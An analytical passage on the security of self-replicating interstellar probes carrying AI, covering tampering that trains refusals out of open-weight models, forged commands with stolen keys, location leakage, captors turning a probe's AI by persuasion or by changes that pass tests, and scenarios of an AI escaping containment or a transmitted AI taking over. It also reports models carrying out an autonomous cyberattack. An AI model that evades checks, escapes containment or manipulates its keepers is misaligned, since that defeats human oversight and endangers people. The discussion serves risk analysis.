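Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a sender would presumably do the same, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models with public weights, using nine kinds of tampering, and measured how fully each altered model answered harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. This included five models with extra defences against tampering.

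Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about hazardous biology from the training text and trained models from scratch. The models' other abilities didn't suffer. The models withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

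That is encouraging, but the longest retraining used only about 0.05 percent as much text as the original training, and a state could retrain on much more. The models could also use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it along with a question. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

This approach is even harder with a seed, because the sender could keep knowledge of weapons out of the AI but couldn't leave out mining, chemistry, rocket engines and robotics, which a captor could turn to military use. If the seed also carried an archive of genomes and synthetic biology, as Ivliev imagines, the captor would have much of the missing information on the same craft.

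### What a captor could do with the designs and keys

A captor could use the designs to build weapons, build seeds without a generation limit, or make ordinary goods cheaply. The captor would not need to defeat the original seed's safeguards, because the new machines would not contain them.

A captor who obtains keys can use them to impersonate the sender or the seed. With a seed's secret key, the captor could send home false reports that all was well. If the seed had authority to command its offspring, the captor could give them orders too. The sender can limit the damage by giving each seed a different key that works only for its own descendants. A single key for the whole fleet would be simpler, but one capture would compromise every seed. A shared key can also be slow to replace, as the GPS key was.

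The captor's location affects how long forged orders can work before a warning arrives. Suppose two seeds are each 10 light-years from home and 5 light-years from each other. Someone seizes one and uses a stolen fleet key to send orders to the other. The forged orders arrive after 5 years. The seeds' sender can't learn of the capture for 10 years, and a warning takes another 10 to reach the second seed, so the captor has a 15-year head start.

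If the thief sends the orders from Earth, the sender's warning travels the same route at the same speed, so a sender who notices the theft after a week is only a week behind at every star. Seeds could wait a year before carrying out any order to change their keys or limits, which would give a warning time to arrive. The warning would need a separate key, or the thief could forge warnings too. A one-year delay would not protect against a captor with a 15-year lead.

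### Seizure in orbit and takeover by radio

A seed in Earth orbit would be within reach of other spacecraft. In 2018 France's defence minister accused Russia of flying a satellite close to a French-Italian military satellite in 2017 to intercept its signals. In 2020 an American servicing craft docked with a commercial satellite that wasn't designed for docking, and in 2022 a Chinese craft towed a dead navigation satellite into a different orbit. The owners consented to both operations, but they show that a spacecraft can take hold of another one that wasn't built for it. A sender would have good reason to keep a seed locked until it was beyond the reach of other spacecraft.

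An attacker might also target the people and computers that control the spacecraft. In February 2022 a cyberattack on the ground systems of a satellite internet network cut off tens of thousands of customers. The United States, Britain and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia. Signatures on the command link wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over the computer that signs the commands. Splitting the signing key among several control centres would help, for the same reason it helps a fleet.

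AI may let captors with few skilled people carry out such attacks. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI models in internal testing carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Who owns and answers for a seized seed

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, capturing a seed wouldn't make it the captor's property. Article VIII leaves ownership of a space object unchanged wherever it goes. The country that registered the object keeps jurisdiction over it, and other parties to the treaty must return it if they find it.

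The treaty is less clear about who owns copies of the seed. Article VIII mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", which might cover copies that a seed builds on an asteroid. But the passage is about objects launched into space, and a copy made from asteroid metal was never launched from Earth. The sender could claim every copy, while a captor could claim whatever it built with its own materials.

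After a capture, the sender's government could share responsibility with the captor's. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space, so the captor's government would be responsible for the capture. But Article VII makes the launching country liable for damage its space object causes. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching country must pay for damage on the Earth's surface even if it was not at fault. It can avoid paying if the country claiming compensation caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, but the convention has no similar exception for damage caused by a thief from a third country. The sender's government might therefore have to compensate the victims of a stolen seed and then try to recover the money from the captor's government. For damage in space, the convention requires proof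 of fault, which would help a sender who had protected the seed carefully.

The treaty does not require a captor to delete what it has copied. China had months to examine the EP-3 before returning it in pieces. A captor could likewise return a seed and keep copies of its weights and designs.

The law gives even less guidance when humans capture someone else's probe. The science writer Keith Cooper asked Frans von der Dunk, a professor of space law, who could claim an alien probe found in the Solar System. Von der Dunk replied that the treaty doesn't mention such probes. He thought the best reading would treat one like an asteroid, so a government could license someone to take its technology. Cooper fears that rival countries and companies would race to reach it first, and that the probe might defend itself.

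## Whether it matters what an extraterrestrial civilisation learns

Unlike a human captor, an extraterrestrial one may not know where Earth is or roughly what humans can build, and it could learn both from a seed. Some writers think this is dangerous enough to rule out sending anything that extraterrestrials might find. Others reply that a distant civilisation could learn the important parts by observing Earth with a telescope.

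### The case for hiding

In *Location-Private Interstellar Communication*, the computer security researchers Jonker, Mauw and Radomirović note that the discovery of new peoples on Earth has often ended in their subjugation or elimination. They see no reason to assume that extraterrestrials are selfless. They want a moratorium on interstellar messages until someone finds a way to keep Earth's location secret, and would even consider destroying Pioneer 11, which is leaving the Solar System carrying a map to Earth.

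Even a simple message reveals the sender's location and shows that the sender can transmit across interstellar space but can't travel fast enough to make transmitting unnecessary. A seed's plans would also show what the sender can build, and a genome archive like Ivliev's might show how to harm the sender.

Some of these secrets last much longer than others. Nearby stars drift past one another at about 20 km/s, so the sender's star would move less than a light-year in 10,000 years, and a captor could still find it. The sender's biology would probably also change slowly. But a seed that flies 100 light-years at 1 percent of the speed of light delivers designs that are 10,000 years old. These might still be valuable to a less advanced captor, but would be a poor guide to the sender's current defences.

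### What encryption can't hide

Encryption can hide archives, designs and star maps, but it can't disguise the craft itself.

| Evidence | What a captor could infer | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Isotopes in the materials | Roughly what part of the Galaxy they came from (carbon-12 outnumbers carbon-13 by about 89 to 1 in the Solar System, but by nearer 70 to 1 in the gas between nearby stars) | Building from ore at the destination |
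| Dust pits and cosmic-ray damage | How long the craft has been in flight | Replacing the hull after arrival |
| Workmanship | How precise the sender's tools are, and perhaps its units of measurement | Very little, if the machine has to work |
| Direction of arrival | The line on which the craft's last stop lies | An indirect route |

Replication removes some of this evidence. Jonker and colleagues suggest sending a device to an ore-rich body to build new probes from raw material there, so that anyone who captures a later generation would have metal from the last stop rather than from home. They expect this to prevent a civilisation from tracing the probes home unless it can travel across the Galaxy and visit the places where each generation was built in turn.

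The AI is a harder problem. If it was trained on human writing, a captor could learn from it that its makers live on the third of eight planets around a yellow star. The sender could filter such facts out of the training text, but the seed needs a star map to navigate, and a captor might use the map to work out where its makers live. Human star maps are most complete near the Sun, because astronomers can see faint stars only when they are close, so a captor could look for the point around which the map is most complete.

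### Tracing the flight path

Astronomers have tried to trace natural interstellar objects that entered the Solar System back to their home stars by calculating the past paths of the objects and the stars. For 'Oumuamua, the first such object known, *Interstellar Objects and Exocomets* (2023) gives the criteria for a possible home as a pass within half a parsec (1.6 light-years) of a star at less than 10 km/s. The early searches found no definite home.

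In *3I/ATLAS*, Pérez-Couto, Torres and colleagues (2025) traced the path of the third known interstellar object back 10 million years and compared it with the paths of 3.6 million stars. They found 62 high-confidence close passes, but none explained the object's origin. They estimate that they found only about a quarter of all its encounters, because nobody has measured the full motions of most stars. The errors became too large when they tried to go back further.

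Better measurements would help only up to a point. Zhang (2017), in *Prospects for Backtracing 1I/'Oumuamua and Future Interstellar Objects*, calculated how long it takes for small deflections by passing stars to make an object's earlier path unknowable:

τ ≈ 1/√(2πnμ)

Here n is the number of stars per unit volume and μ is a typical star's mass multiplied by the gravitational constant. Near the Sun, τ is about 30 million years, and a typical object travels about 700 parsecs (2,300 light-years) in that time. For 'Oumuamua, uncertainty about its speed and direction reduced the limit to about 5 million years and 100 parsecs.

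Seeds would be far easier to trace to their home star than comets. Ivliev's would fly at 3,000 km/s, about 150 times as fast as Zhang's typical object. The deflection from a passing star falls with the square of the speed, so it would be about 22,500 times smaller for a seed. If a captor measured a seed's approach as accurately as astronomers measured 'Oumuamua's, and the seed had flown directly from a star 100 light-years away, the cone of possible paths would contain, on average, fewer than 0.01 unrelated stars, so the captor would almost certainly identify the right one.

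To trace a seed to its origin, though, the captor would have to record its arrival. Once the seed has braked and settled on an asteroid, its orbit no longer shows where it came from.

### Reporting home without pointing to it

A seed's messages could also lead a captor to its sender. Gertz and Marcy (2022) argue in *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* that a civilisation can avoid revealing its position by talking to strangers only through a local probe. The strangers can then trace the signals only to the probe, not to the civilisation's star.

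The probe is also meant to report home, which is a problem because a captor who holds the transmitter can see exactly where it points. The beam is hard to intercept from the side because it is so narrow. A laser beam from a one-metre transmitter has an opening angle of about 0.07 arcseconds and would be 15 million km wide by the time it reached Alpha Centauri. A receiver of one square metre there would catch one photon in 2 × 10²⁰. With the energy from 100 kg of uranium-235, the probe could still deliver about 2 × 10¹³ bits, enough to send Freitas's description of a seed twice.

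Gertz and Marcy would speed up the link with a chain of relays, because halving the distance between stations quadruples the data rate. A chain to Alpha Centauri with a relay every 0.01 light-years would need about 420 relays. A captor who found two of them would know the line along which to look for the rest. Gertz and Marcy suggest sending the same message by many routes, each starting toward a different nearby star, so that the message still gets through if a relay breaks. This would also give a captor several directions to choose from.

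Outsiders might intercept communications between probes without capturing a probe. *Search for an Alien Communication from the Solar System to a Neighbor Star* (2021) describes an attempt to do this, based on the idea that self-replicating probes have already linked neighbouring stars across the Galaxy. If a probe in the Solar System were transmitting to Wolf 359, one of the nearest stars, Earth could pass through the beam once a year. Astronomers looked for optical messages with two robotic telescopes and detected none.

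In *A Plan of Operations for a Von Neumann – Bracewell Probe*, Watson (2026) has each probe report only to the probe that built it. He thinks that a finder would learn at worst which half of the sky the sender lives in, and that anyone who saw the probe arrive would know this anyway. He expects that even a civilisation with industry but no spaceflight could see a probe braking, though it might not recognise it.

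He is right about a single probe that contains no other information. But the captor also learns the location of the probe's parent, which in turn contains the location of its own parent. Watson's probes fly at a tenth of the speed of light and take about 50 years per hop. A captor travelling at the same speed could trace 24 generations back to their origin in about 1,200 years, if it could capture a probe at every stop.

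Jonker and colleagues would break this trail by having each probe destroy itself after replicating. A probe would then have no parent to report to, so a reply would have to travel on new probes that copy themselves and spread out in different directions until one happens to reach home. This would better protect the sender's secrecy but require much more replication.

They expect their probes to keep the secret from a civilisation that can travel only within its own planetary system, because such a civilisation is unlikely to get hold of anything sent from Earth. That assumption fails for a seed, which would enter the civilisation's planetary system to mine its asteroids.

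### What Earth already gives away

Cortellesi (2020) argues in *Reworking the SETI Paradox* that deliberate messages add no unique risk, because Earth is already detectable. Its air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, long enough for light from Earth to have crossed the Galaxy. In *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), a visiting probe would first look for water and oxygen. Closer in, it could measure the waste heat of cities and pick up radio stations whose output rises and falls with daylight.

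Some of these signs can be detected from farther away than others. Oxygen suggests life but not industry. Radio does show industry, but the earliest broadcasts have travelled only about 100 light-years, and the signals fade with distance. Jonker and colleagues cite an estimate by John Billingham and James Benford that even the powerful, focused messages sent so far become undecipherable to present-day technology after a few dozen light-years and unrecognisable as artificial after a few hundred.

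A seed could be the first sign of human industry that some civilisations are able to detect, even though radio waves from Earth would always arrive earlier. Radio waves that left on launch day would reach a star 100 light-years away 9,900 years before a seed travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light.

Some designers want the probe to reveal its origin. Ronald Bracewell, the radio astronomer who proposed messenger probes in 1960, imagined that the first television picture from one would show a constellation and then zoom in on its home star. An Ambassador is also meant to inform, and hiding the sender's address would defeat the purpose of either probe.

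### The map on the Voyagers

Four spacecraft, Pioneer 10 and 11 and the two Voyagers, already carry a map to Earth that Frank Drake designed in 1971. *NASA sent a map to space to help aliens find Earth* (Drake and Ransom, 2020) explains how it works. Fourteen lines run from the Sun to fourteen pulsars, which are the spinning remains of dead stars. Each line's length gives a rough distance, and binary marks along it give the pulsar's rotation period. No two pulsars spin at quite the same rate, so a finder could identify them and use them to locate the Sun. According to PBS, recognising a few of the fourteen would be enough.

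Pulsars slow down at a steady, measurable rate, so a finder could also compare the periods on the map with the current ones to calculate when the craft launched.

Drake and Ransom expect the map's pulsars to fade within millions to tens of millions of years. Ransom, a pulsar astronomer, has designed a replacement that uses faster pulsars. These age thousands of times more slowly, and the periods of their orbits around companion stars also identify them. The article puts the new map's life at billions of years, but in a talk, *Finding Earth*, Ransom and Drake put it at hundreds of millions. They would gladly send the new map, so that someone might one day know that humans existed.

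In *How a NASA Spacecraft May Help Aliens Find Earth* (2017), the journalist Nadia Drake asked her father, Frank Drake, about the danger of the map NASA sent into space. He recalled that he and his colleagues were optimists who never considered it. When other news outlets reported this as regret, she published a correction, *No, a Map NASA Sent to Space Is Not Dangerous to Earth* (2017), in which he called the map "not dangerous at all". He thought extraterrestrials would probably never see it, and that if they did, it might be millions of years from now, when they might not be able to read it. Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist who studies the ethics of such messages, agreed that the map adds no significant risk, since radio signals travel faster and are easier to detect.

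This is convincing for the Voyagers, mostly because they are small, slow, not aimed at any star and will soon fall silent. A seed, by contrast, goes straight to a chosen star, fires its engines to stop and starts mining. If it carried Drake's map, a finder could easily read the map after a flight of a few thousand years, and every copy of the seed could carry the map to another star.

### What the messaging debate adds

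Researchers have argued about deliberate messages for decades. The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev pointed out that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) calls this the SETI paradox. *Mutual detectability* (2020) argues that the two sides don't always have an equal incentive to signal first. By its reasoning, civilisations on habitable planets around stars fainter than the Sun have reason to signal us, but we have no reason to signal them.

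Others think silence is safer. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), staying hidden is the better strategy in game theory if the possible loss is annihilation. This is the "Dark Forest" idea, named after Liu Cixin's novel. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, warn of a Hobbesian trap, in which two civilisations that can't understand each other attack out of mutual fear. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, answer that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many unseen ones and that some mechanism keeps them from attacking.

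Unseen parties matter a great deal in the mathematics. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike a civilisation one has found, and ten of them assume that everyone who might act is known. Dam gives an example with an aggressor that is certain to keep attacking. Over three time steps, a civilisation that strikes first expects to survive for 2.63 steps, against 1.91 if it does nothing, an advantage of 0.72. But unseen parties might punish the strike or protect a civilisation that held back, which could make doing nothing better by up to 0.9 steps. Striking is sure to be the better bet only if the chance of an unseen party acting is at most

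0.72 / (0.72 + 0.9) ≈ 0.445

Over 200 later steps, the limit falls to 0.039.

The same reasoning should make a cautious captor hesitate to seize a seed, because a sender who has hidden its location is an unseen party. Korhonen (2013) makes a related argument in *MAD with Aliens?* that deterrence could work between stars. But distance weakens deterrence, because a sender 100 light-years away couldn't respond to a capture for at least 200 years. In Dam's example with six later steps, the limit rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen party can respond before the fifth of them.

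Other assumptions don't carry over to seeds at all. Dam assumes a fixed chance that each attack succeeds, but a captor that copies a seed becomes stronger. Cortellesi points out that whoever transmits a message fully controls its content, strength and direction. The sender of a seed loses much of that control once the seed starts choosing targets for its offspring. A message is also useless until someone translates it, whereas a captor can learn from watching a factory work without knowing its makers' language.

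Critics of messaging extraterrestrials object that a few people are taking a risk for all of humanity without its consent, with consequences that may not arrive for thousands of years. The objection applies more strongly to self-replicating seeds, because launching one would commit humanity to contacts without anyone having chosen each one.

### When the finder is far behind

A captor may be unable to understand a seed. Smith (2022), in *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations*, argues that the first probe to reach another civilisation will probably not be one of the sender's earliest, because faster probes launched later will overtake the early ones.

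In Smith's simplest model, probe speed starts at Voyager 2's 15 km/s and rises by that amount every century. A Voyager would take 80,000 years to reach a very near star. A probe launched about 2,730 years later at 420 km/s would be the first to arrive, more than 74,000 years before the Voyager. For a star 100 light-years away, the first to arrive would be a probe launched 14,000 years into the programme. He concludes that reverse engineering might be difficult, and that a finder may learn little new from the Voyager records.

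He acknowledges that part of this gap comes from his model's assumption that the finder has no interstellar craft of its own. The speeds are also guesses. Still, the basic point is sound as long as the sender keeps improving and launching its probes.

A technological gap protects a seed less than it would protect an ordinary probe, because a seed carries its own instructions and factory. A less advanced captor wouldn't need to understand the chips if it could get the seed to make them, though it would probably need the AI's help.

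### Whether a seed reveals more than its sender already does

Whether it matters what a civilisation learns from a captured seed depends mostly on how advanced that civilisation is. One far more advanced than ours could probably find Earth without help and would have little use for the seed's designs. A far less advanced civilisation might value the designs enormously but couldn't reach Earth, at least until it had learned to use them.

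The greatest danger to the sender is capture by a civilisation with similar technology that is too far away to notice Earth's radio signals. That civilisation could learn from a single captured seed that humans exist, where they live and how to build a craft that can reach them. It could eventually discover humans and their location with a telescope, but not how to build the craft.

A sender who wanted to reveal as little as possible could send seeds only to stars that its radio signals have already reached. For humans, those stars lie within about 100 light-years, a range that includes all 10,000 of Ivliev's first targets. A seed could still reveal the sender's existence if the signals were too weak for anyone there to notice, and the limit would not protect the seed's designs.

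## Whether a more capable captor could turn the AI, and whether a found seed is safe to run

A captor more advanced than the sender could try to turn the seed's AI, so that it works for the captor while still appearing loyal to the sender. Whoever finds a seed faces the opposite risk, that an AI offering to explain the cargo may still be working for its makers. Both the sender and the finder have to decide whether to trust an AI that may be smarter than they are.

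### Predicting a more capable AI

Hein and Baxter consider what would happen if an Ambassador, the type of probe meant for first contact, met an extraterrestrial intelligence. They think this intelligence might be a machine far more capable than the probe's AI, because it would probably have started developing much earlier. The Ambassador could observe it, send it a message, withdraw or destroy itself. To choose well, the Ambassador would have to predict how the other intelligence would respond.

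Reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that this is difficult because anyone who could predict a smarter agent's actions in detail would already be as smart as that agent. Fallenstein and Soares were considering an AI that improves itself and has to trust its future versions. Even in that case, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), working out how far to trust something more powerful than oneself "seems very hard".

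Less detailed predictions are still possible. The online article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. An Ambassador wouldn't know how the stranger worked or what it was trying to do.

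Hein and Baxter therefore make the problem easier by supposing that the probe has obtained the alien AI's entire code. They ask whether the probe could then prove that the code is safe.

### The argument from Löb's theorem

The checker in their argument, ProofSeeker, is a program that searches through all possible proofs and stops only if it finds a valid proof of a given statement X. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is that X is provable whenever the claim "if ProofSeeker finds a proof of X, then X is true" is provable.

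If X is the statement "the alien program is safe", the theorem implies that ProofSeeker can show its own verdict would be reliable only if it can already prove that the program is safe. Hein and Baxter go further and conclude that ProofSeeker can't prove the program safe at all, because it is a weaker reasoner than the program it is checking.

That last step is an assumption. Löb's theorem doesn't concern which of two programs is more powerful, and a simple checker can sometimes prove things about a very capable program. For example, if a program reasons for a century and then prints either "yes" or "no", whatever it has concluded, a checker might need only the last few lines of code to confirm that it will never print anything else.

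A theorem that Henry Rice proved in the 1950s supports their general claim better. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will behave in a given way. But the Ambassador has only one program to judge, and the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about that one. A more practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to define "safe" precisely enough to prove that a program is safe.

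Hein and Baxter also argue, plausibly, that the two AIs would have different goals. So many goals are possible that AIs from different civilisations are very unlikely to share them, unless AI designs converge for some unknown reason. They then infer that the encounter would probably not be cooperative, but only because they define a cooperative encounter as one between AIs with identical goals. An AI that wanted knowledge and a probe that wanted metal could both gain from a trade.

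They doubt the usual safeguards would help, because a developer can try to give a new AI the right goals, but an alien AI would already have its own. Still, they think a meeting could be harmless, and suggest that empathy might help each side understand the other's values.

### An AI that changes itself only on proof

Hein and Baxter argue only that the probe couldn't predict the stranger. Whether the stranger could turn the probe depends partly on how the probe's AI decides to change itself. They suggest a Gödel machine for a Philosopher, the probe that plans its own research. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes this as an AI that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that making the change now would serve its goals better than leaving the code alone.

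In theory, this is strong protection against persuasion. A captor who wanted the AI to adopt new goals would have to prove that adopting them served the old ones. But the proofs start from axioms, statements the machine takes as given about its hardware, its surroundings and what counts as a reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine's total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-digit input reads 11. A captor who controlled that input could set it to 11 each time the machine obeyed, and the machine could then correctly prove that obeying would increase its reward. If the captor changed the hardware instead, the axioms about it would be false and the proofs would be unreliable.

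Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an AI that builds its own successors. To trust a successor that acts on the same kind of proofs, the AI would have to prove that everything its own proof system proves is true. A system that could prove this about itself could prove anything, including falsehoods. The AI can safely prove this only about a weaker system, so each successor has to use a slightly weaker system than its parent. This might be workable for a seed limited to 24 rounds of copying, because the sender could start with a system strong enough to be weakened 24 times. But if the AI also kept rewriting itself between rounds, the system would have to be weakened many more times.

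*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that avoid this obstacle by claiming less confidence in their own beliefs. According to the online discussion *Löb's theorem*, the obstacle was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016, but became much less important after researchers invented a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

Practical self-improving systems check their changes with tests instead of proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial. Their coding agent rewrites its own tools and tests each new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, its score on one set of tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems that can also rewrite the procedure they use to change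 themselves. A captor could get a malicious change past tests more easily than past proofs, because the changed AI could behave well on every test and differently afterwards.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that a small, trusted checker should examine every change. An untrusted program, however clever, suggests a change and supplies a proof that the change meets a fixed rule. In Amin's working example, the rule is that a change may add new behaviour but must not alter existing behaviour. The checker allowed a change that made the expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, multiply the numbers to give 24. It refused one that would have doubled every numerical result.

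This checker is much less capable than the programs that might send it proposals, so Hein and Baxter's assumption doesn't hold in general. But it enforces only the rule someone has written down, and it protects a seed only while nobody can remove the checker.

### How a captor could turn the AI

A captor could remove the checker without having to persuade the AI of anything. People can already train the refusals out of AI models whose weights they hold, and a more capable captor could presumably make much deeper changes.

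If the captor preferred persuasion, it could practise on copies of the AI. Suppose it tried a different argument on each of 10,000 copies. If each argument had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 99.995 percent. The captor could then use that argument on the original, which would know nothing about the failed attempts. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests that even a highly intelligent system may have logical weak points, such as how it responds to a proof about its own future actions. A captor with thousands of copies could search for these weak points systematically.

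### A turned seed that comes home

A turned seed would still have its keys and its memories of home, so it could produce valid digital signatures and answer any secret question the sender had given it before launch.

Hein and Baxter describe three kinds of transmission that a captor could exploit, although they present them as benefits:

- The probe's AI could send a copy of itself back to the Solar System, or on to another probe.
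- It could send a "world model", a simulation that people at home could use to explore the distant star system.
- It could send a record of its dealings with extraterrestrials, which developers would use to train later AIs.

The sender would have to run the first two as software. The third is only data, but whoever writes an AI's training data can influence how that AI behaves. A turned seed could also come back itself or send one of its offspring.

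Testing how a returning AI behaves would help more than checking its credentials. Suppose 1,000 AIs return, and captors have turned 10 of them. All 1,000 have valid credentials, so a credential check would catch none of the 10. A behavioral test that catches 90 percent of the turned AIs would still let one through on average, and one might be enough to do serious harm.

It would be safer for the sender to run nothing at home that came from a seed. If the AI's weights were supposed to stay fixed, the sender could keep the original weights and ask the seed to transmit only its notes. A captor might have written the notes, but people could read them before showing them to any AI. The sender would lose whatever the AI had learned but couldn't put into words.

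### Running someone else's program

The finder of an alien seed would have no original to compare it with. *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) examines the same problem for a radio message.

They accept that some messages are easy to handle. Scientists could print a picture made of black and white dots and study it on paper, where only its meaning could do harm. A long technical message would be harder to handle because it would probably arrive compressed, and the instructions for decompressing it would be a program. Even mathematical formulas can contain code, because TeX, the system many mathematicians use to typeset them, is a complete programming language.

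Richard Carrigan, a scientist at Fermilab, proposed studying such messages on quarantined computers. Hippke and Learned reply with a story about a message that contains an AI. Its recipients run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10 percent more computing power, and privately offers the cure to a guard whose daughter is dying. It also complains that its confinement is painful, and when news of this leaks out, people start campaigning for its release. Hippke and Learned argue that if the AI has some chance of escaping in any given period, it will eventually get out.

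That is true only if the AI keeps running and its chance of escape doesn't fall towards zero. With a constant 1 percent chance each year, it would have a 50 percent chance of escaping within 69 years. But if its keepers erased it after one year, its total chance of escape would be 1 percent. If they kept it running and halved the chance every year, the total would never exceed 2 percent.

Hippke and Learned are right that no precaution gives certainty, but they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives rather than destroy every complex one. They believe the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large, though they calculate neither. They also advise humans to send only simple content such as plain text, pictures and music, and never code. A seed would break that rule, so a cautious finder might destroy it even if its sender was friendly.

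Finders can also learn a good deal without running anything. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control an advanced AI, but accepts that people can verify a simple, fixed program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, by reading its source code. Once finders understood how the sender had compressed the data, they could write their own program to decompress it. Engineers could study a furnace design as they would any other drawing. The AI's weights would be much harder to judge, because reading billions of numbers reveals little about what an AI will do.

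If the finders did run the AI, they could limit what they accepted from it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that trusting another agent is easier if it may only think and supply proofs, not act. A found AI could work on mathematics while a small checker like Amin's verified its proofs. This would be fairly safe, but the finders would give up most of what they wanted, such as a cure for cancer, because those things don't come with a mathematical proof that they are harmless.

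Accidental infection is less of a worry. Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, explains that a computer virus has to suit the machines it attacks, and that aliens hundreds of light-years away couldn't know how ours work. Michael Garrett, who is leading a revision of the rules for handling signals from extraterrestrials, told Cooper that scientists might study a downloaded AI in quarantine, with no outside network connections. He thought there would probably always be some risk that it would connect anyway.

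### Turchin's transmitted AI

Turchin describes the danger in the most detail in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) In his scenario, a bright beacon leads astronomers to a weaker signal that carries more information. Pictures in the signal explain symbols for electronic parts, then show the plan of a simple computer. The rest of the signal is a program for that computer, which the astronomers can simulate on their own machines.

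The message includes a reason to run the program, such as a promise of medical help, power over rivals or protection from an enemy. The program is what Turchin calls a seed AI, a small AI that can improve itself. It gains control of the outside world and turns the material of the Solar System into a transmitter that sends the same message to other stars.

Turchin's later article, *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, sets out what this would require. The AI would have to be small enough to transmit. The senders would have to be close enough to deliver a large amount of data but too far away to travel here easily. New civilisations with radio telescopes but no advanced AI to protect them would have to keep appearing.

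Turchin thinks hostile messages could be common even if hostile civilisations were rare, because a civilisation that fell victim to one would put much of its energy into sending it on. He supposes a victim would send ten million times as many signals as a healthy civilisation, so one victim among ten million healthy civilisations would send half of all messages. This assumes that healthy civilisations spend as little on sending messages as humans do.

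In the 2013 post, he estimated the risk of human extinction by multiplying six probabilities.

| What has to happen | Turchin's guess |
|---|---|
| Other civilisations exist within communication range | 10% |
| A self-improving AI is possible and small enough to send | 90% |
| Civilisations that could make such an attack exist where their signals could reach us | 50% |
| Humans find the signal while they are still vulnerable | 50% |
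| Somebody runs the program and loses control of it | 90% |
| The AI kills everyone | 80% |

The six numbers, all personal judgements, multiply to 1.62 percent. He rounded this to about 1 percent for the twenty-first century and considered it accurate only to within a factor of ten. The fourth number, the chance of finding such a signal while humans are vulnerable, looks especially high, because he expected that period to last only about 20 years, until humans had a powerful AI of their own in around 2030. If that chance were one in 1,000, the total would fall to about 0.003 percent.

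Turchin became less sure of the figure. In a working draft, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, he wrote that nobody could estimate these probabilities numerically, but still gave a total of about 1 percent. In the later article, he dropped the figure and wrote that the risk "may be regarded as minor".

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI this capable would send out probes at nearly the speed of light, so it wouldn't need to trick anyone by radio. Another LessWrong commenter, gwern, added that a message works only on civilisations at the right stage of development, while a probe could affect any planetary system. Turchin replied that probes at 80 percent of the speed of light would cover only about half the volume that a signal could reach in the same time (0.8³ = 0.512). Seeds moving at 1 percent of the speed of light, as Ivliev assumes, would cover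 only a millionth of it, so messages have a large advantage only over slow seeds.

### When the find is a craft

A message can do nothing to a computer until somebody runs it. A working seed brings its own computers, power supply and robots, and could be mining a moon before anyone noticed it or had the chance to decide whether to switch it on. It could also spend years studying human broadcasts and technology, so Cooper's reassurance about computer viruses would no longer apply.

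A craft is in one respect easier to contain than a message, because it is in one place and its finders can control who gets near it, at least until it copies itself. Anyone with a suitable telescope could receive a repeating signal, and Turchin's main worry is that one of the many recipients would run the program.

If the seed arrives as a message, Turchin recommends keeping its source secret, running nothing, jamming the signal and waiting until humans have their own advanced AI to inspect it. Cooper worries more about one country keeping the information to itself, and would prefer that several observatories around the world have it. Sharing a message prevents a monopoly but gives more people the chance to run it. If the seed arrives on a spacecraft, rival countries could guard it jointly, and each could stop the others from switching it on.

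The finders of a dormant seed could leave it far from Earth and study it there. To isolate it, they would need to keep it away from raw materials, sunlight and radio signals without waking it. They could copy its memory to storage with no processor or network connection. If they later ran the AI, they could use their own isolated computers for a fixed time, ask only questions they had agreed in advance, and then erase it. If the seed was already active, they would have to shut it down before any of this could work.

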